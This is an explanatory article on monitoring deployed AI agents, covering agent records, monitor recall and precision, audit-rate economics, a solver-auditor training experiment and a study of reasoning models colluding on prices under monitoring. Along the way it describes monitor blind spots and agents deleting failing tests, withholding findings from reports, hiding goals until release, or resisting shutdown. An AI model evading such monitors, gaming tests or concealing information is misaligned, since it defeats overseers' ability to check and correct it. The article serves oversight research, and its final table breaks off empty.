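# Monitoring deployed AI agents whose internal activity the developer cannot fully observe

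## What a developer can and cannot see of a deployed agent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. An agent may now work for hours with nobody watching. Its developer, the company that trained the model, still has to find out whether it followed its instructions, and usually does this by monitoring. The developer keeps records of the agent's activity, and a monitor, which is a program or a second AI model, scores those records for signs of misbehaviour, such as deleting files unrelated to the task or reporting work that the agent never did. People then investigate the cases that the monitor flags.

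In 2026, several large developers disclosed that their agents had gone beyond what they were authorized to do. The Indian Express reported that by that autumn, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching 50 petabytes of records to find out what its agents had done.

### The records of one run

In an ordinary job, a programmer tells a coding agent that a test of the login code fails and asks it to fix the fault. (A test here is a short program that checks whether another program works.) The agent leaves a trace at each step as it runs the test, reads the error message, opens the source file, changes two lines, runs the test again and reports that it passes.

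| Step | In the transcript | In the telemetry | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer gives the instruction | The instruction | Account and time of the request | None |
| The model works out what to try | The chain of thought, if the developer keeps it | Time and size of the exchange with the model | None |
| The agent opens the source file | The tool call and the file's text | A file-read event | None |
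| The agent edits the file | The edit | A file-write event | Two changed lines |
| The agent reruns the test | The command and its output | New processes for the compiler and the test; any network connections | Compiled files |
| The agent reports | The closing message | End of the session | The repair, once the programmer accepts it |

The transcript is the stored record of the run: instructions, tool calls, their results and any written reasoning that the developer keeps. This reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model writes for itself while working out what to do. Telemetry, such as network and access logs, is recorded by the surrounding systems and so doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Activations, the numbers computed inside the model at every step where it processes text, are also evidence, but they are lost unless someone stores them.

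None of these records is enough alone. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to find and fix a bug in an authentication module. At the operating-system level, this task appears as file reads, a compiler run and a test run. If a web page misled the agent into planting a back door, a tool-call log would show a successful call to run a script, and a system-event log would show a shell process writing to a file. Honest work could equally produce both entries.

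AgentSight therefore records both the traffic between agent and model and the events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. To decide which model reply caused which event, it traces which process started which, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and matches file names or commands in the reply against those in the event. In a small trial, with three runs of each of three programming jobs, this slowed the agent by 2.9 percent on average, which suggests that collecting the evidence adds little overhead. Reading the evidence is harder because there can be so much of it. In a test where a planted web page misled an agent during a build, the program recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. Six agents working together on one project left 3,153 events even after merging.

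### Why the view stays partial

Everything the model does passes through its activations, so a developer who stores them has, in a sense, the whole computation, but lacks a way to read it. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, make this point about a model's parameters, the fixed numbers that training produces. Anyone with access can print them out, but working out what they compute together is very hard. They also consider the reply that better technology will solve this, and answer that access to internal states wouldn't by itself let anyone reliably infer what an agent is trying to do. That holds for present methods, though it's a judgement about plausibility, not a proof. Researchers do get partial readings from activation probes, small classifiers that score activations for a property such as deception.

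The chain of thought is the most appealing evidence because it is in plain language. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring it as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But experiments on models have shown that the text may leave out what drove a choice. Rauba and colleagues add that an agent's explanation of a decision is typically reconstructed after the fact, and that models that reason in internal numbers instead of words would leave less text to read.

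The volume of agent activity also makes it hard to review. One analysis by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covered about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. A reviewer who gave each session five minutes would need more than 33,000 hours, or about sixteen years of full-time work. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, expects agents that work at superhuman speed and scale to be costly to monitor for this reason. And if checking a job takes longer than doing it, the principal might as well have done it. This is why developers use AI models as monitors. These models don't tire, but Rauba and colleagues point out that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose information when the text is long.

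The evidence of what an agent did may also be spread across several transcripts. An agent may hand parts of a job to subagents, each with its own instructions, tools and working text, and receive only their reports. A monitor that reads only the main transcript then misses the work behind those reports. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that some coordination between agents can be seen only by looking at the group as a whole.

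Long runs similarly spread evidence over time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), persistence gives an agent more opportunities for unwanted actions, and permitting each step doesn't ensure that the overall result is acceptable. OpenAI responded by adding monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of actions in a run.

Some actions happen after the run ends. If the agent writes a script that the computer's scheduler starts that night, two of AgentSight's clues fail, because the script's parent process is the scheduler and the model's last reply is hours old. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to the files and network connections that an agent touches, so that a later action can still be traced to the exchange with the model that caused it. The overhead averaged below 8 percent.

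A developer may also lack permission to look at customers' data. Many customers build their own agents, which send requests to the model through an API. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company can't reliably link those requests into sessions, and that privacy constraints prevent its staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. For that study, Anthropic had a model classify 998,481 separate tool calls, but the company couldn't tell whether a financial trade in the sample had gone through, or whether a person at the customer's end later reviewed the agent's work. Anthropic can, however, follow a job from start to finish in Claude Code, its own product.

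### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists have studied this situation for decades as the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent, which in this older sense means anyone who acts for somebody else, and the agent knows things the principal doesn't. Rauba and colleagues apply the theory to AI agents, whether the principal is a person or another model that hands out subtasks.

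Hidden action is conduct that the principal can't observe directly, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold mine, where the employer sees how much gold comes up but not how hard the miner works. Hard work brings a rich find with probability 2/3, and idling brings one with probability 1/3. If the employer initially thought hard work and idling equally likely, a rich find would raise the probability of hard work only to 2/3, so the outcome is fairly weak evidence about the action. In their AI version, a deployed agent acquires information during a job and withholds it. In the login example, the agent might notice that the same fault exposes passwords elsewhere and leave that out of its report, and the test would still pass.

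Hidden information concerns what the agent is like, which economists call its type, and the problem exists before any work begins. The seller of a used car, for example, knows whether it has a serious defect, but the buyer doesn't. Similarly, an AI model may have goals that conflict with its developer's and conceal them until after release. Rauba and colleagues concede that the line between hidden information and hidden action is blurrier for AI than for car sales, because nobody signs a contract with a model. They treat public release as the nearest equivalent. The distinction still affects the choice of remedy, because better monitoring helps against hidden action, while hidden type calls for stronger tests before release.

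The design of a monitor depends little on whether the agent has interests of its own. Kolt observes that AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence. An agent may loosen the login test through a misunderstanding or to finish sooner, but the altered file is the same, and the developer needs to find it either way. Whether the agent has interests matters more for penalties, which work only on an agent that responds to them.

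### Who runs the agent, and when the check happens

How much evidence a developer holds depends on who runs the agent. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the agent on machines the company controls, so the developer can keep full transcripts, telemetry and activations if it chooses. Internal deployment also has particular stakes. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that internal agents help with safety research and with training new models, where a misaligned agent could sabotage efforts to understand the risks.

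Outsiders see much less of this. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation METR, treats internal agents as a separate case. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR raw chains of thought and non-public information about their monitoring. But the companies could withdraw silently and redact whatever they liked, so the reviewers' access, though good, depended on their consent.

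In external deployment, customers run the agent, and what the developer can see ranges from whole sessions in its own product to isolated requests over an API.

Monitoring also differs in when review happens. In offline monitoring, review comes after the agent has acted. In the usual arrangement for internal agents, as GovAI describes it, a monitor reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones, then human reviewers judge the flagged cases and decide how to respond. Blocking review happens before an action takes effect. According to The Indian Express, METR has described a simple version in which one AI system examines each action an agent proposes and, if it looks harmful, pauses the run and calls in a person. Blocking review can prevent the deletion of a database, which offline review can't undo. But it delays the agent and has to judge each step before the later ones exist, whereas offline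 review can draw on the whole run.

People can also block an agent's actions. Claude Code asks its user to approve every action by default, but Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the median stayed around 45 seconds. Experienced users still supervised the agent, and interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns, against 5 percent for newer users. They had moved from approving each action to intervening when something looked wrong, which depends on their noticing the problem.

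### Four measures of a monitor

Suppose agents produce 1,000 transcripts in a day and 10 of them contain misbehaviour. The figures below are invented to show how the standard measures relate to each other.

| | Flagged | Read, not flagged | Never reached the monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent | 24 | 768 | 198 | 990 |
| Total | 30 | 770 | 200 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of agent activity that reaches a monitor, here 800 of 1,000 transcripts, or 80 percent. Recall is the share of real misbehaviour that the monitor flags. It flagged 6 of the 8 bad transcripts it read, a recall of 75 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent activity that it flags, here 24 of 792 transcripts, or about 3 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misbehaviour, here 6 of 30, or 20 percent.

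A false-positive rate of 3 percent sounds good, yet four alerts in five are false, because innocent transcripts so outnumber bad ones. If *b* is the share of transcripts that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If one transcript in 10,000 is bad instead of one in 100, the same monitor's precision drops to about 0.25 percent, and reviewers would have to read about 400 alerts to find each real case. Accuracy is not a useful measure here because a monitor that never flagged anything would correctly classify about 99 percent of the transcripts in the table.

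The share of misbehaviour a developer catches is coverage multiplied by recall, provided that bad runs are as common among unread transcripts as among the rest. With 80 percent coverage and 75 percent recall, the developer catches 60 percent, or 6 of 10 cases. But if all ten cases were among the 200 transcripts that never reached the monitor, the developer would catch none of them, even though coverage would still be 80 percent. GovAI accordingly asks companies to report the monitored share of model outputs separately for each type of deployment.

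## How often to check and how much to penalise

Every audit takes time and money, so a developer has to decide how many runs to audit and what to do when an audit finds misbehaviour. Economists have studied the same decisions for police forces and tax inspectors since 1968, when Gary Becker proposed that an offender weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI models that check each other's work.

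### When misbehaviour pays

A coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the fault that the test exposed. The agent gains *g* from the deletion, faces an audit with probability *p*, and receives a penalty *F* if the audit finds the deletion. Its average penalty is *pF*, so it benefits from deleting the test when *g* is greater than *pF*. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 100, the developer has to audit one run in ten to cancel the gain. The same arithmetic applies to any agent that responds to gains and penalties, though scholars dispute whether these mean anything to an AI model.

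This assumes that an audit always finds the truth. A real one has a recall, *q*, and a false-positive rate, *f*. An agent that misbehaves now expects to lose *pqF*. An honest agent expects to lose *pfF*, because some audits wrongly condemn it. Only the difference between these losses gives the agent a reason to be honest, so deterrence requires

*p*(*q* − *f*)*F* ≥ *g*.

With the same gain and penalty as before, the share of runs that the developer must audit depends heavily on how well the audit works:

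| Recall (*q*) | False-positive rate (*f*) | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% of runs |
| 90% | 5% | 12% |
| 60% | 5% | 18% |
| 15% | 5% | 100% |

The last row is the limit, because with recall any lower, the agent would still gain from misbehaving even if the developer audited every run. Missing reasoning or scattered transcripts lower *q*, and the developer has to compensate by auditing more runs, until it is auditing all of them. Better detection helps most when recall is low. Raising recall from 15 to 60 percent cuts audits by more than four-fifths, while raising it from 60 to 90 percent cuts them by about a third.

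Agarwal and colleagues derive the same condition for their own model, but also account for errors by the agent, which may try to do honest work and get it wrong, or try to bluff and happen to be right. Penalties are less effective against an agent that makes such errors, because they depend partly on luck. If the probability that the result is the opposite of what the agent attempted is ε, the left-hand side of the condition is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.1, the 18 percent in the table becomes 23 percent.

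### Why a heavier penalty is not enough

The condition depends on the product of *p* and *F*. Auditing one run in a hundred with a penalty of 1,000 should therefore deter as well as auditing one in ten with a penalty of 100, and it would take only a tenth as many audits. But a developer can't just keep raising the penalty, for several reasons.

Penalties have an upper limit. A developer can lower an agent's training reward, take away its access or withdraw the model, and nothing is harsher than withdrawal. Kolt points out that shutting down an agent in a high-stakes role may cause significant economic losses. If the developer would not actually withdraw the model, threatening to do so does not increase *F*.

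Heavy penalties also fall on honest agents. At the lowest audit rate that deters misbehaviour, an honest agent expects to lose *gf*/(*q* − *f*). That is 0.9 points with 60 percent recall and 5 points, half the gain from misbehaviour, with 15 percent recall. The penalty *F* doesn't appear in this expression, so combining heavier penalties with rarer audits leaves the average loss unchanged but concentrates it in a few large mistakes, such as withdrawing a model that did nothing wrong. If an agent can decline work, declining becomes its best choice when an honest job is worth less to it than the expected loss from false accusation.

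A developer that uses its maximum penalty for small violations has no heavier penalty left to discourage large ones, a problem economists call marginal deterrence. Suppose audits are accurate but reach only 8 percent of runs, and that deleting one test gains the agent 10 points while switching off the whole test suite gains 15. If the penalty is 100 points for either, the agent expects to lose 8 points whichever it does, so it prefers to switch off the suite, for a net gain of 7 rather than 2. If the penalty for deleting one test is lowered to 20, the net gain from doing so rises to 8.4, and the agent prefers the lesser offence.

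Finally, the penalty affects whoever does the checking.

### When checking is also a choice

Audits that keep finding nothing look like wasted effort to the person or model carrying them out. Economists call this situation an inspection game. In the version Agarwal and colleagues analyse, one AI model, the solver, produces an answer, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send it for a costly check. An answer is aligned if it is what the principal wanted and misaligned otherwise. In the simplest form of the game, the check makes no mistakes.

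| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Ω | The solver's extra gain from a misaligned answer | 0.2 |
| r_A − r_M | What the solver loses if an audit finds misalignment | 2 |
| r_catch | The auditor's reward for catching a misaligned answer | 1 |
| r_fp | The auditor's loss for auditing an aligned answer | 0.5 |
| r_audit | The cost of any audit | 0.1 |

If the auditor checked everything, the solver would always behave, and the auditor could save money by stopping. Once it stopped, the solver would misbehave and auditing would be worthwhile again. So neither model can settle on always doing the same thing, provided that Ω is positive but smaller than the penalty gap r_A − r_M and that catching misbehaviour earns the auditor more than an audit costs. In the only equilibrium (a state where neither side gains by changing its behaviour), each side randomises its choices so that the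 other does equally well with either option.

The solver is indifferent when its expected loss from an audit equals its gain, which is Becker's condition again:

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

For the auditor, let *a* be the share of answers that are aligned. An audit is worth (1 − *a*)r_catch − *a*r_fp − r_audit on average. Setting this to zero gives

aligned share = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

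With the example values, the solver is aligned 0.9/1.5 = 60 percent of the time and the auditor checks 0.2/2 = 10 percent of answers. The aligned share doesn't depend on the solver's penalty, and the table below shows the consequences.

| Change | Aligned | Audited | Misaligned and never audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example values | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| Penalty gap doubled to 4 | 60% | 5% | 38% |
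| Audit cost halved to 0.05 | 63% | 10% | 33% |
| Loss from auditing aligned answers cut to 0.2 | 75% | 10% | 23% |
| Reward for a catch doubled to 2 | 76% | 10% | 22% |

Doubling the penalty halves the number of audits but does not change alignment, so slightly more misalignment goes unnoticed. Alignment improves only when the auditor has a stronger incentive to audit.

Researchers on inspection games call this the paradox of penalties, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim to have discovered it. They also report that people in laboratory experiments only partly follow the theory. Inspectors check less when punishments rise, but offenders respond to the punishments more than the equilibrium predicts, so heavier penalties still have some effect. The lower rows of the table need similar caution, since other work has found that rewarding inspectors can change violation rates in unexpected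 directions. Learning systems may also circle around the equilibrium instead of settling into it.

There is an exception when the auditor can wrongly find aligned answers guilty. If the reward for each guilty verdict is large enough, these false verdicts alone can make auditing worthwhile. The auditor then checks everything, and the solver always behaves. Agarwal and colleagues consider this outcome undesirable when audits take a lot of resources.

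### Committing to an audit rate

Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, note that a checker who could set an audit rate in advance and keep to it would deter every infraction by checking slightly more often than Becker's threshold, *g*/*F*. In the example above, a developer committed to auditing 11 percent of answers would get full alignment, whereas the auditor in the inspection game checks 10 percent and gets 60 percent alignment. The committed developer has to keep auditing even once the solver behaves and every audit finds nothing. With this commitment, heavier penalties work as Becker expected, because doubling the penalty lets the developer halve the audits without any increase in misbehaviour.

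Che and colleagues think that regulators often lack this power to commit. An AI developer is probably better placed because it can write a random audit rate into its software. But the people in charge can still lower the rate, and they will be tempted to when the budget is tight and months of audits have found nothing. One remedy in the economic literature, which Agarwal and colleagues review, is to hand the checking to a supervisor who is rewarded separately. This can restore commitment, but it gives the supervisor a chance to collude with those being supervised.

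Agarwal and colleagues propose their own partial commitment for training. A cheap auditor model screens every answer from another model and sends those it flags to an expensive judge, which may be a person. The judge also reviews a random share of the unflagged answers, and neither model is told in advance which ones. The judge can therefore find errors even if the auditor flags nothing, and an error found this way can count against both models.

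Screening can reduce the penalty needed to deter misbehaviour. Suppose the auditor flags 60 percent of bad runs and 5 percent of honest ones, and the judge, who makes no mistakes, reviews all flagged runs and 10 percent of the rest. The judge then reviews 64 percent of bad runs and 14.5 percent of honest ones, so a penalty of about 16 is enough to deter a gain of 10. If the judge instead reviewed 14.5 percent of all runs at random, which is about as much work when misbehaviour is rare, the penalty would have to be about 69. Screening has this advantage only while the auditor flags bad runs more often than honest ones, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the rates can drift as both models adapt.

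### An experiment with two coding models

Agarwal and colleagues tried their approach on two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming. One copy, the solver, reads a problem and either writes code or declines. The other, the auditor, reads the code and either writes one test that it predicts the code will fail or stays silent. The researchers then run reference tests on the code and count any attempted solution that fails them as a hallucination, so the term covers ordinary mistakes as well as bluffing.

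Each outcome also gets a score for how much the principal would like it. Correct code that the auditor leaves alone scores 1, a caught error 0.5, declining 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught error −1. The two models train on a reward table rather than on these scores. In each round, a controller picks one of eight tables, which differ in how they treat errors, false alarms and declining. Both models train under that table for a while, and the controller measures the resulting score on fresh problems before picking again. The full run had 80 rounds.

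For comparison, the researchers trained one pair of models with a fixed table of right-or-wrong rewards, another pair with the fixed default table on which the other seven are based, and a solver with no auditor. These are the hallucination rates, as shares of all answers:

| Training | Held-out problems | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 85.3% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% | 56.8% |
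| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% | |
| Fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% | |

The changing rewards cut hallucinations on held-out problems by 52 percent relative to the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, they cut hallucinations by 32 percent relative to the fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

Much of this improvement came from declining problems. When forced to attempt every LiveCodeBench problem, the trained solver failed 85 percent of them, about the same as the original model. It failed 99 percent of the problems it would otherwise have declined, so it had learned fairly well which ones were beyond it. But it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards, and by the principal's own scores it did worse there than the original model. In another trial, a solver trained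 alone with a small reward for declining declined 97.5 percent of the held-out problems and every problem on LiveCodeBench.

The pair with the default rewards is the most informative for anyone designing a monitor. Its solver lost a point whenever the auditor caught an error, but the auditor almost stopped checking. By the 46th round it stayed silent 99.7 percent of the time, so the penalty hardly ever applied and the error rate barely moved. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with the inspection game, in which auditing is no longer worthwhile once correct answers become common. That may be part of the reason, but the solver still got about 60 percent of held-out problems wrong. A simpler reason may also be that, under these rewards, the auditor lost nothing by staying silent about bad code, but lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 points for an unusable test.

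The evidence is also thin because the researchers made only one training run per method, so luck could account for some of the differences. The controller's final estimates for the eight reward tables were very close, with the default table third, so the gain didn't come from finding one clearly better table. The researchers suspect that changing the rewards helped the models out of bad habits. A side experiment suggests that the changes shouldn't come too fast, since fewer changes with longer training in between gave better results.

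The experiment's main limitation is that it provides little evidence about deployed agents. The solver gave one answer to one problem without using tools, and tests immediately showed whether the answer was correct. An agent that works for hours on a company's systems rarely produces work that is so easy to grade.

### Whether AI agents can be deterred

Kolt doubts that the economics of punishment carries over to AI agents. People fear fines and prison because they care about money and freedom, and by default an AI agent cares about neither. It may not mind a bad reputation either. A developer could try to build in these concerns, but Kolt argues that this might backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Punishment also does little to prevent failures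 caused by incompetence.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid most of this objection by defining incentives more narrowly. In their usage, a model has an incentive towards some behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. The model doesn't have to want anything or think about rewards. The gain Ω is then a tendency left over from earlier training. For example, models trained on human approval tend to give a plausible answer when they should admit that they don't know. The penalty is a lower reward, which changes the model's parameters.

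This reading withstands Kolt's criticism, but it also implies a limit on what auditing can achieve. In training, *p* is the share of episodes that someone checks and *F* is the reward lost. After release, an audit can change the agent's behaviour only if the developer uses the result in further training or tells the agent about it. The experiment is consistent with this. The final solver and the original, untrained auditor together scored 0.18 on the principal's scale, against 0.21 for the same solver with the fully trained auditor. The solver's better habits had become part of the model and no longer depended on who was checking. False positives in training can therefore do lasting damage, because they teach the model to avoid honest conduct. Training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning carries further risks.

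Deterrence in the everyday sense would mean that an agent behaves better because it knows someone is watching. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a test of this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Two copies of the model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, and the researchers ran each condition 20 times. They measured collusion by profit, on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (monopoly). The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93.

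| Instructions to both copies | Average price | Profit scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| The same, and behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| The same, and thoughts will be monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| The same, and both will be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
| Maximise profit, avoid collusion and avoid penalties | $1.96 | 0.21 ± 0.27 |
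| Maximise profit, with another copy imposing fines | $1.64 | 0.39 ± 0.22 |

Telling the model that its behaviour would be monitored lowered collusion a little on average, but the intervals overlap so much that there may have been no effect. Instructing it to avoid both collusion and penalties pushed prices above the monopoly level while profits fell, which looks more like confusion than deterrence. When the instructions hinted at collusion, adding that the model's thoughts would be monitored made it collude significantly more.

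The fines are weaker evidence against deterrence than they seem, because they came to a few percent of profit while the colluding firms earned about 23 percent more than they would have under competition. Becker's condition wouldn't predict much deterrence from fines that small. Concurrent work by Syrnikov and colleagues found larger improvements in a different market game, although profits there also stayed above the competitive level.

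The results also may not extend to stronger models. The same researchers found that instructions against collusion worked better on GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, and they suggest that the extra text made the small model less rational. A model that follows instructions more reliably might also respond more to a warning about monitoring. But until someone shows that such a warning works on the agent in question, a developer shouldn't count on it to reduce misbehaviour.

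### Checking when the risk changes

Even an agent that ignores penalties is worth checking if the check can stop harm. The developer must then decide when a check is worth the resources it takes. Che and colleagues study this for a risk that comes and goes, such as a software vulnerability that attackers exploit until someone patches it. In their model, the risk is either high or low, and the checker can't see which. Infractions can happen only when the risk is high, so catching one proves that the risk is high, while finding none during active checking suggests that it is low. When the checker isn't checking, she learns nothing, and her estimate of the risk drifts back to the long-run average.

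In a case based on the numbers in one of their illustrations, periods of high and low risk each last one month on average, so the long-run chance of high risk is 50 percent. A month of high risk brings four infractions, and each costs 1 unless the checker stops it. Full-time checking stops them all and costs 1.5 a month. Checking is therefore worth its immediate cost whenever the chance of high risk is above 37.5 percent (1.5 divided by 4).

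A checker who ignores all past records expects harm of 2 a month, so she checks all the time, at a cost of 1.5 a month. Another checker updates her estimate from what she finds and checks fully only when it is above 37.5 percent. In the long run, this saves her nothing. When her estimate falls to 37.5 percent, she checks less and no longer learns enough for it to fall further. At that level, the harm she lets through costs as much as the checking she avoids, so her average loss is still 1.5 a month. Che and colleagues prove that, in general in their model, past data have no long-run value to a checker who considers only the immediate benefit of each check.

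The policy that does best in the long run counts information as part of the benefit of checking. In this example, the checker keeps checking all the time when her estimate falls below 37.5 percent. At a lower threshold, she cuts back to checking part of the time, just enough to keep the estimate steady until she next catches something. A developer that audits only the kinds of run that look risky from past records makes the same mistake as the short-sighted checker, because it gradually stops learning about everything else and can't tell a safe group of agents from one that nobody has looked at.

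Che and colleagues then let offenders respond to penalties, and the paradox of penalties returns. If the checker ignores records or is short-sighted, a heavier penalty leads her to check less, and infractions stay the same. If she values information, heavier penalties do reduce infractions, because her wish to learn acts like a commitment to check more than the immediate harm would justify. This benefit disappears if offenders can see the same detection records as the checker, since they can then adjust their behaviour as her estimate changes. A developer therefore has some reason to keep audit histories out of files that its agents can read.

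The theory assumes many separate offenders, each too small a share of the total to influence the checker's future estimates. This assumption is doubtful for thousands of copies of one AI model, because they may all behave alike.

Che and colleagues suggest a scoring rule for a developer with several groups of agents and a limited budget for checks. A group's score is the highest cost of checking at which the group would still be worth checking, counting what the developer would learn. The developer spends the budget on the group with the highest score. As checks there find nothing, its score tends to fall, while the scores of neglected groups may rise as the developer's knowledge of them goes out of date, until another group has the highest score. If a check finds an infraction, that group's score jumps and it gets priority. The rule isn't guaranteed to be optimal for a small number of groups,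 but it keeps the developer from permanently ignoring those that currently look safe.

All these problems are less severe if some misbehaviour comes to light without a check, for example because a customer complains. The short-sighted checker then keeps learning even when she isn't checking. Her estimate can fall low enough that not checking saves money, and past records may start to save more than they cost.

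## What a further source of evidence is worth

Customer complaints reach the developer for free, but most other evidence, such as network logs, stored activations or a second monitor's verdicts, takes money or effort to collect or read. The developer therefore needs a way to tell which additional sources are worth having. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) gave the standard answer for employers, insurers and anyone else who can't watch what an agent does.

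### When a signal adds something

Holmström's informativeness principle holds that an additional signal has value if and only if it carries information about the hidden action that the existing signals don't already carry. The test uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the agent misbehaved than if it behaved. A ratio above 1 points to misbehaviour, a ratio below 1 points away from it, and a ratio of exactly 1 is uninformative. A new signal *y* adds nothing to an existing signal *x* when the probability of seeing both, given the agent's action *e*, splits into

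*f*(*x*, *y* | *e*) = *g*(*x* | *e*) *h*(*y* | *x*).

The second factor doesn't contain *e*, so once the principal knows *x*, the value of *y* no longer depends on what the agent did.

Suppose that one run in 100 contains misbehaviour, and that a transcript monitor flags 60 percent of bad runs and 5 percent of innocent ones, giving its flag a likelihood ratio of 12. The developer is considering two additions. A summary monitor would read only the transcript monitor's verdict and repeat it, reversing it at random one time in ten. A network monitor would read network logs, and its mistakes would be unrelated to the transcript monitor's. The two additions look identical when tested alone, since each flags 58 percent of bad runs and 14 percent of innocent ones.

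| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the run is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript monitor flags | 12 | 11% |
| Summary monitor also flags | 12 | 11% |
| Summary monitor doesn't flag | 12 | 11% |
| Network monitor also flags | 50 | 33% |
| Network monitor doesn't flag | 6 | 6% |

The summary monitor adds nothing here, although it would score respectably in a test. To tell whether an added source of evidence helps, the developer has to measure how it performs on runs that the first monitor has already judged. Two AI monitors that read the same transcript will probably fall between these extremes.

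A signal can also be useful without being about the agent. Holmström gives the example of a repairman whose machine may break down because of his poor work or a part he can't control. Finding out which part failed makes the breakdown better evidence about his work. Similarly, a log of server outages makes a failed run better evidence about an agent's work. By contrast, if precautions make a burglary less likely but don't affect how much the burglar takes, an insurer learns nothing more about the precautions from the size of the loss. The insurer should therefore charge the same deductible for every burglary.

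Holmström proves that even a very noisy signal is worth using if it costs nothing. The noise makes the agent's reward depend more on luck, but the principal can give the signal so little weight that the added risk is negligible and the agent still has slightly more reason to behave. His result doesn't determine how large the benefit is, and it may be smaller than the cost of reading the signal.

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, works through the case of an agent who chooses between high and low effort. The best payment *s* satisfies

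1/*u*′(*s*) = λ + μ(1 − *f*_L/*f*_H),

where *u*′(*s*) is the benefit to the agent of a little more pay, λ and μ are positive constants, and *f*_L and *f*_H are the probabilities of the evidence under low and high effort. Pay varies with the evidence only through the ratio of these probabilities, so stronger evidence of low effort should bring a larger penalty. In the model, the principal already knows that the agent will choose high effort, because the contract makes that the agent's best choice. The evidence is still necessary because without it the contract would give no reason to work.

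The original proof considers only small changes in the agent's effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the principle can fail when larger changes matter too. But these failures require an unlikely coincidence in the numbers, and signals that pass a stricter, global test of informativeness almost always have value.

### Comparing two monitors

The informativeness principle identifies worthless signals but doesn't rank the useful ones. Holmström thought that only the statistician David Blackwell's criterion could rank them in general. By this criterion, one monitor dominates another if the developer could reproduce the second monitor's output by adding random noise to the first's. The dominant monitor is at least as good for every decision. For example, a complete network log dominates a copy with some entries deleted at random. Many pairs of monitors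 can't be ranked this way.

*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) constructs two sources of evidence, P and Q, each of which gives signal 1 or signal 2. In the example, the agent is either honest or deviates from its instructions in one of two ways.

| Agent | Chance of signal 1 from P | Chance of signal 1 from Q |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 50% |
| Deviation 1 | 20% | 40% |
| Deviation 2 | 80% | 73% |

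P is better than Q at telling any two of these agents apart. But suppose that all three are equally likely, and that the developer must decide after one signal whether to let the agent continue or audit it. Continuing is worth 2 if the agent is honest, auditing is worth 1 if it isn't, and a wrong choice is worth nothing. P is useless for this decision because deviating agents, taken together, give signal 1 half the time, just as honest agents do. The developer can do no better than let every agent continue, for an average value of 0.67. With Q, deviating agents give signal 1 about 57 percent of the time, and auditing on signal 1 raises the value to 0.71. Liu proves that P does not dominate Q however many independent signals the developer collects from each. A monitor that is very good at recognising particular kinds of misbehaviour may therefore be a poor guide to whether anything is wrong,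 and a developer should test it on the decision it will inform.

Liu also applies Q to repeated monitoring. The developer collects a block of *n* independent signals and restricts the agent, for example by taking away a tool, if any of them is an alarm. Longer blocks give a deviating agent more chances to set one off. Liu's text names signal 2 as the alarm, but the formulas, 1 − (3/5)^*n* for deviation 1 and 1 − (4/15)^*n* for deviation 2, are the probabilities of at least one signal 1. Signal 1 is also the one that leads to an audit in the example above, so the text probably contains a slip. The formulas give these results, with honest agents added:

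| Signals in the block | Deviation 1 restricted | Deviation 2 restricted | Honest agents restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
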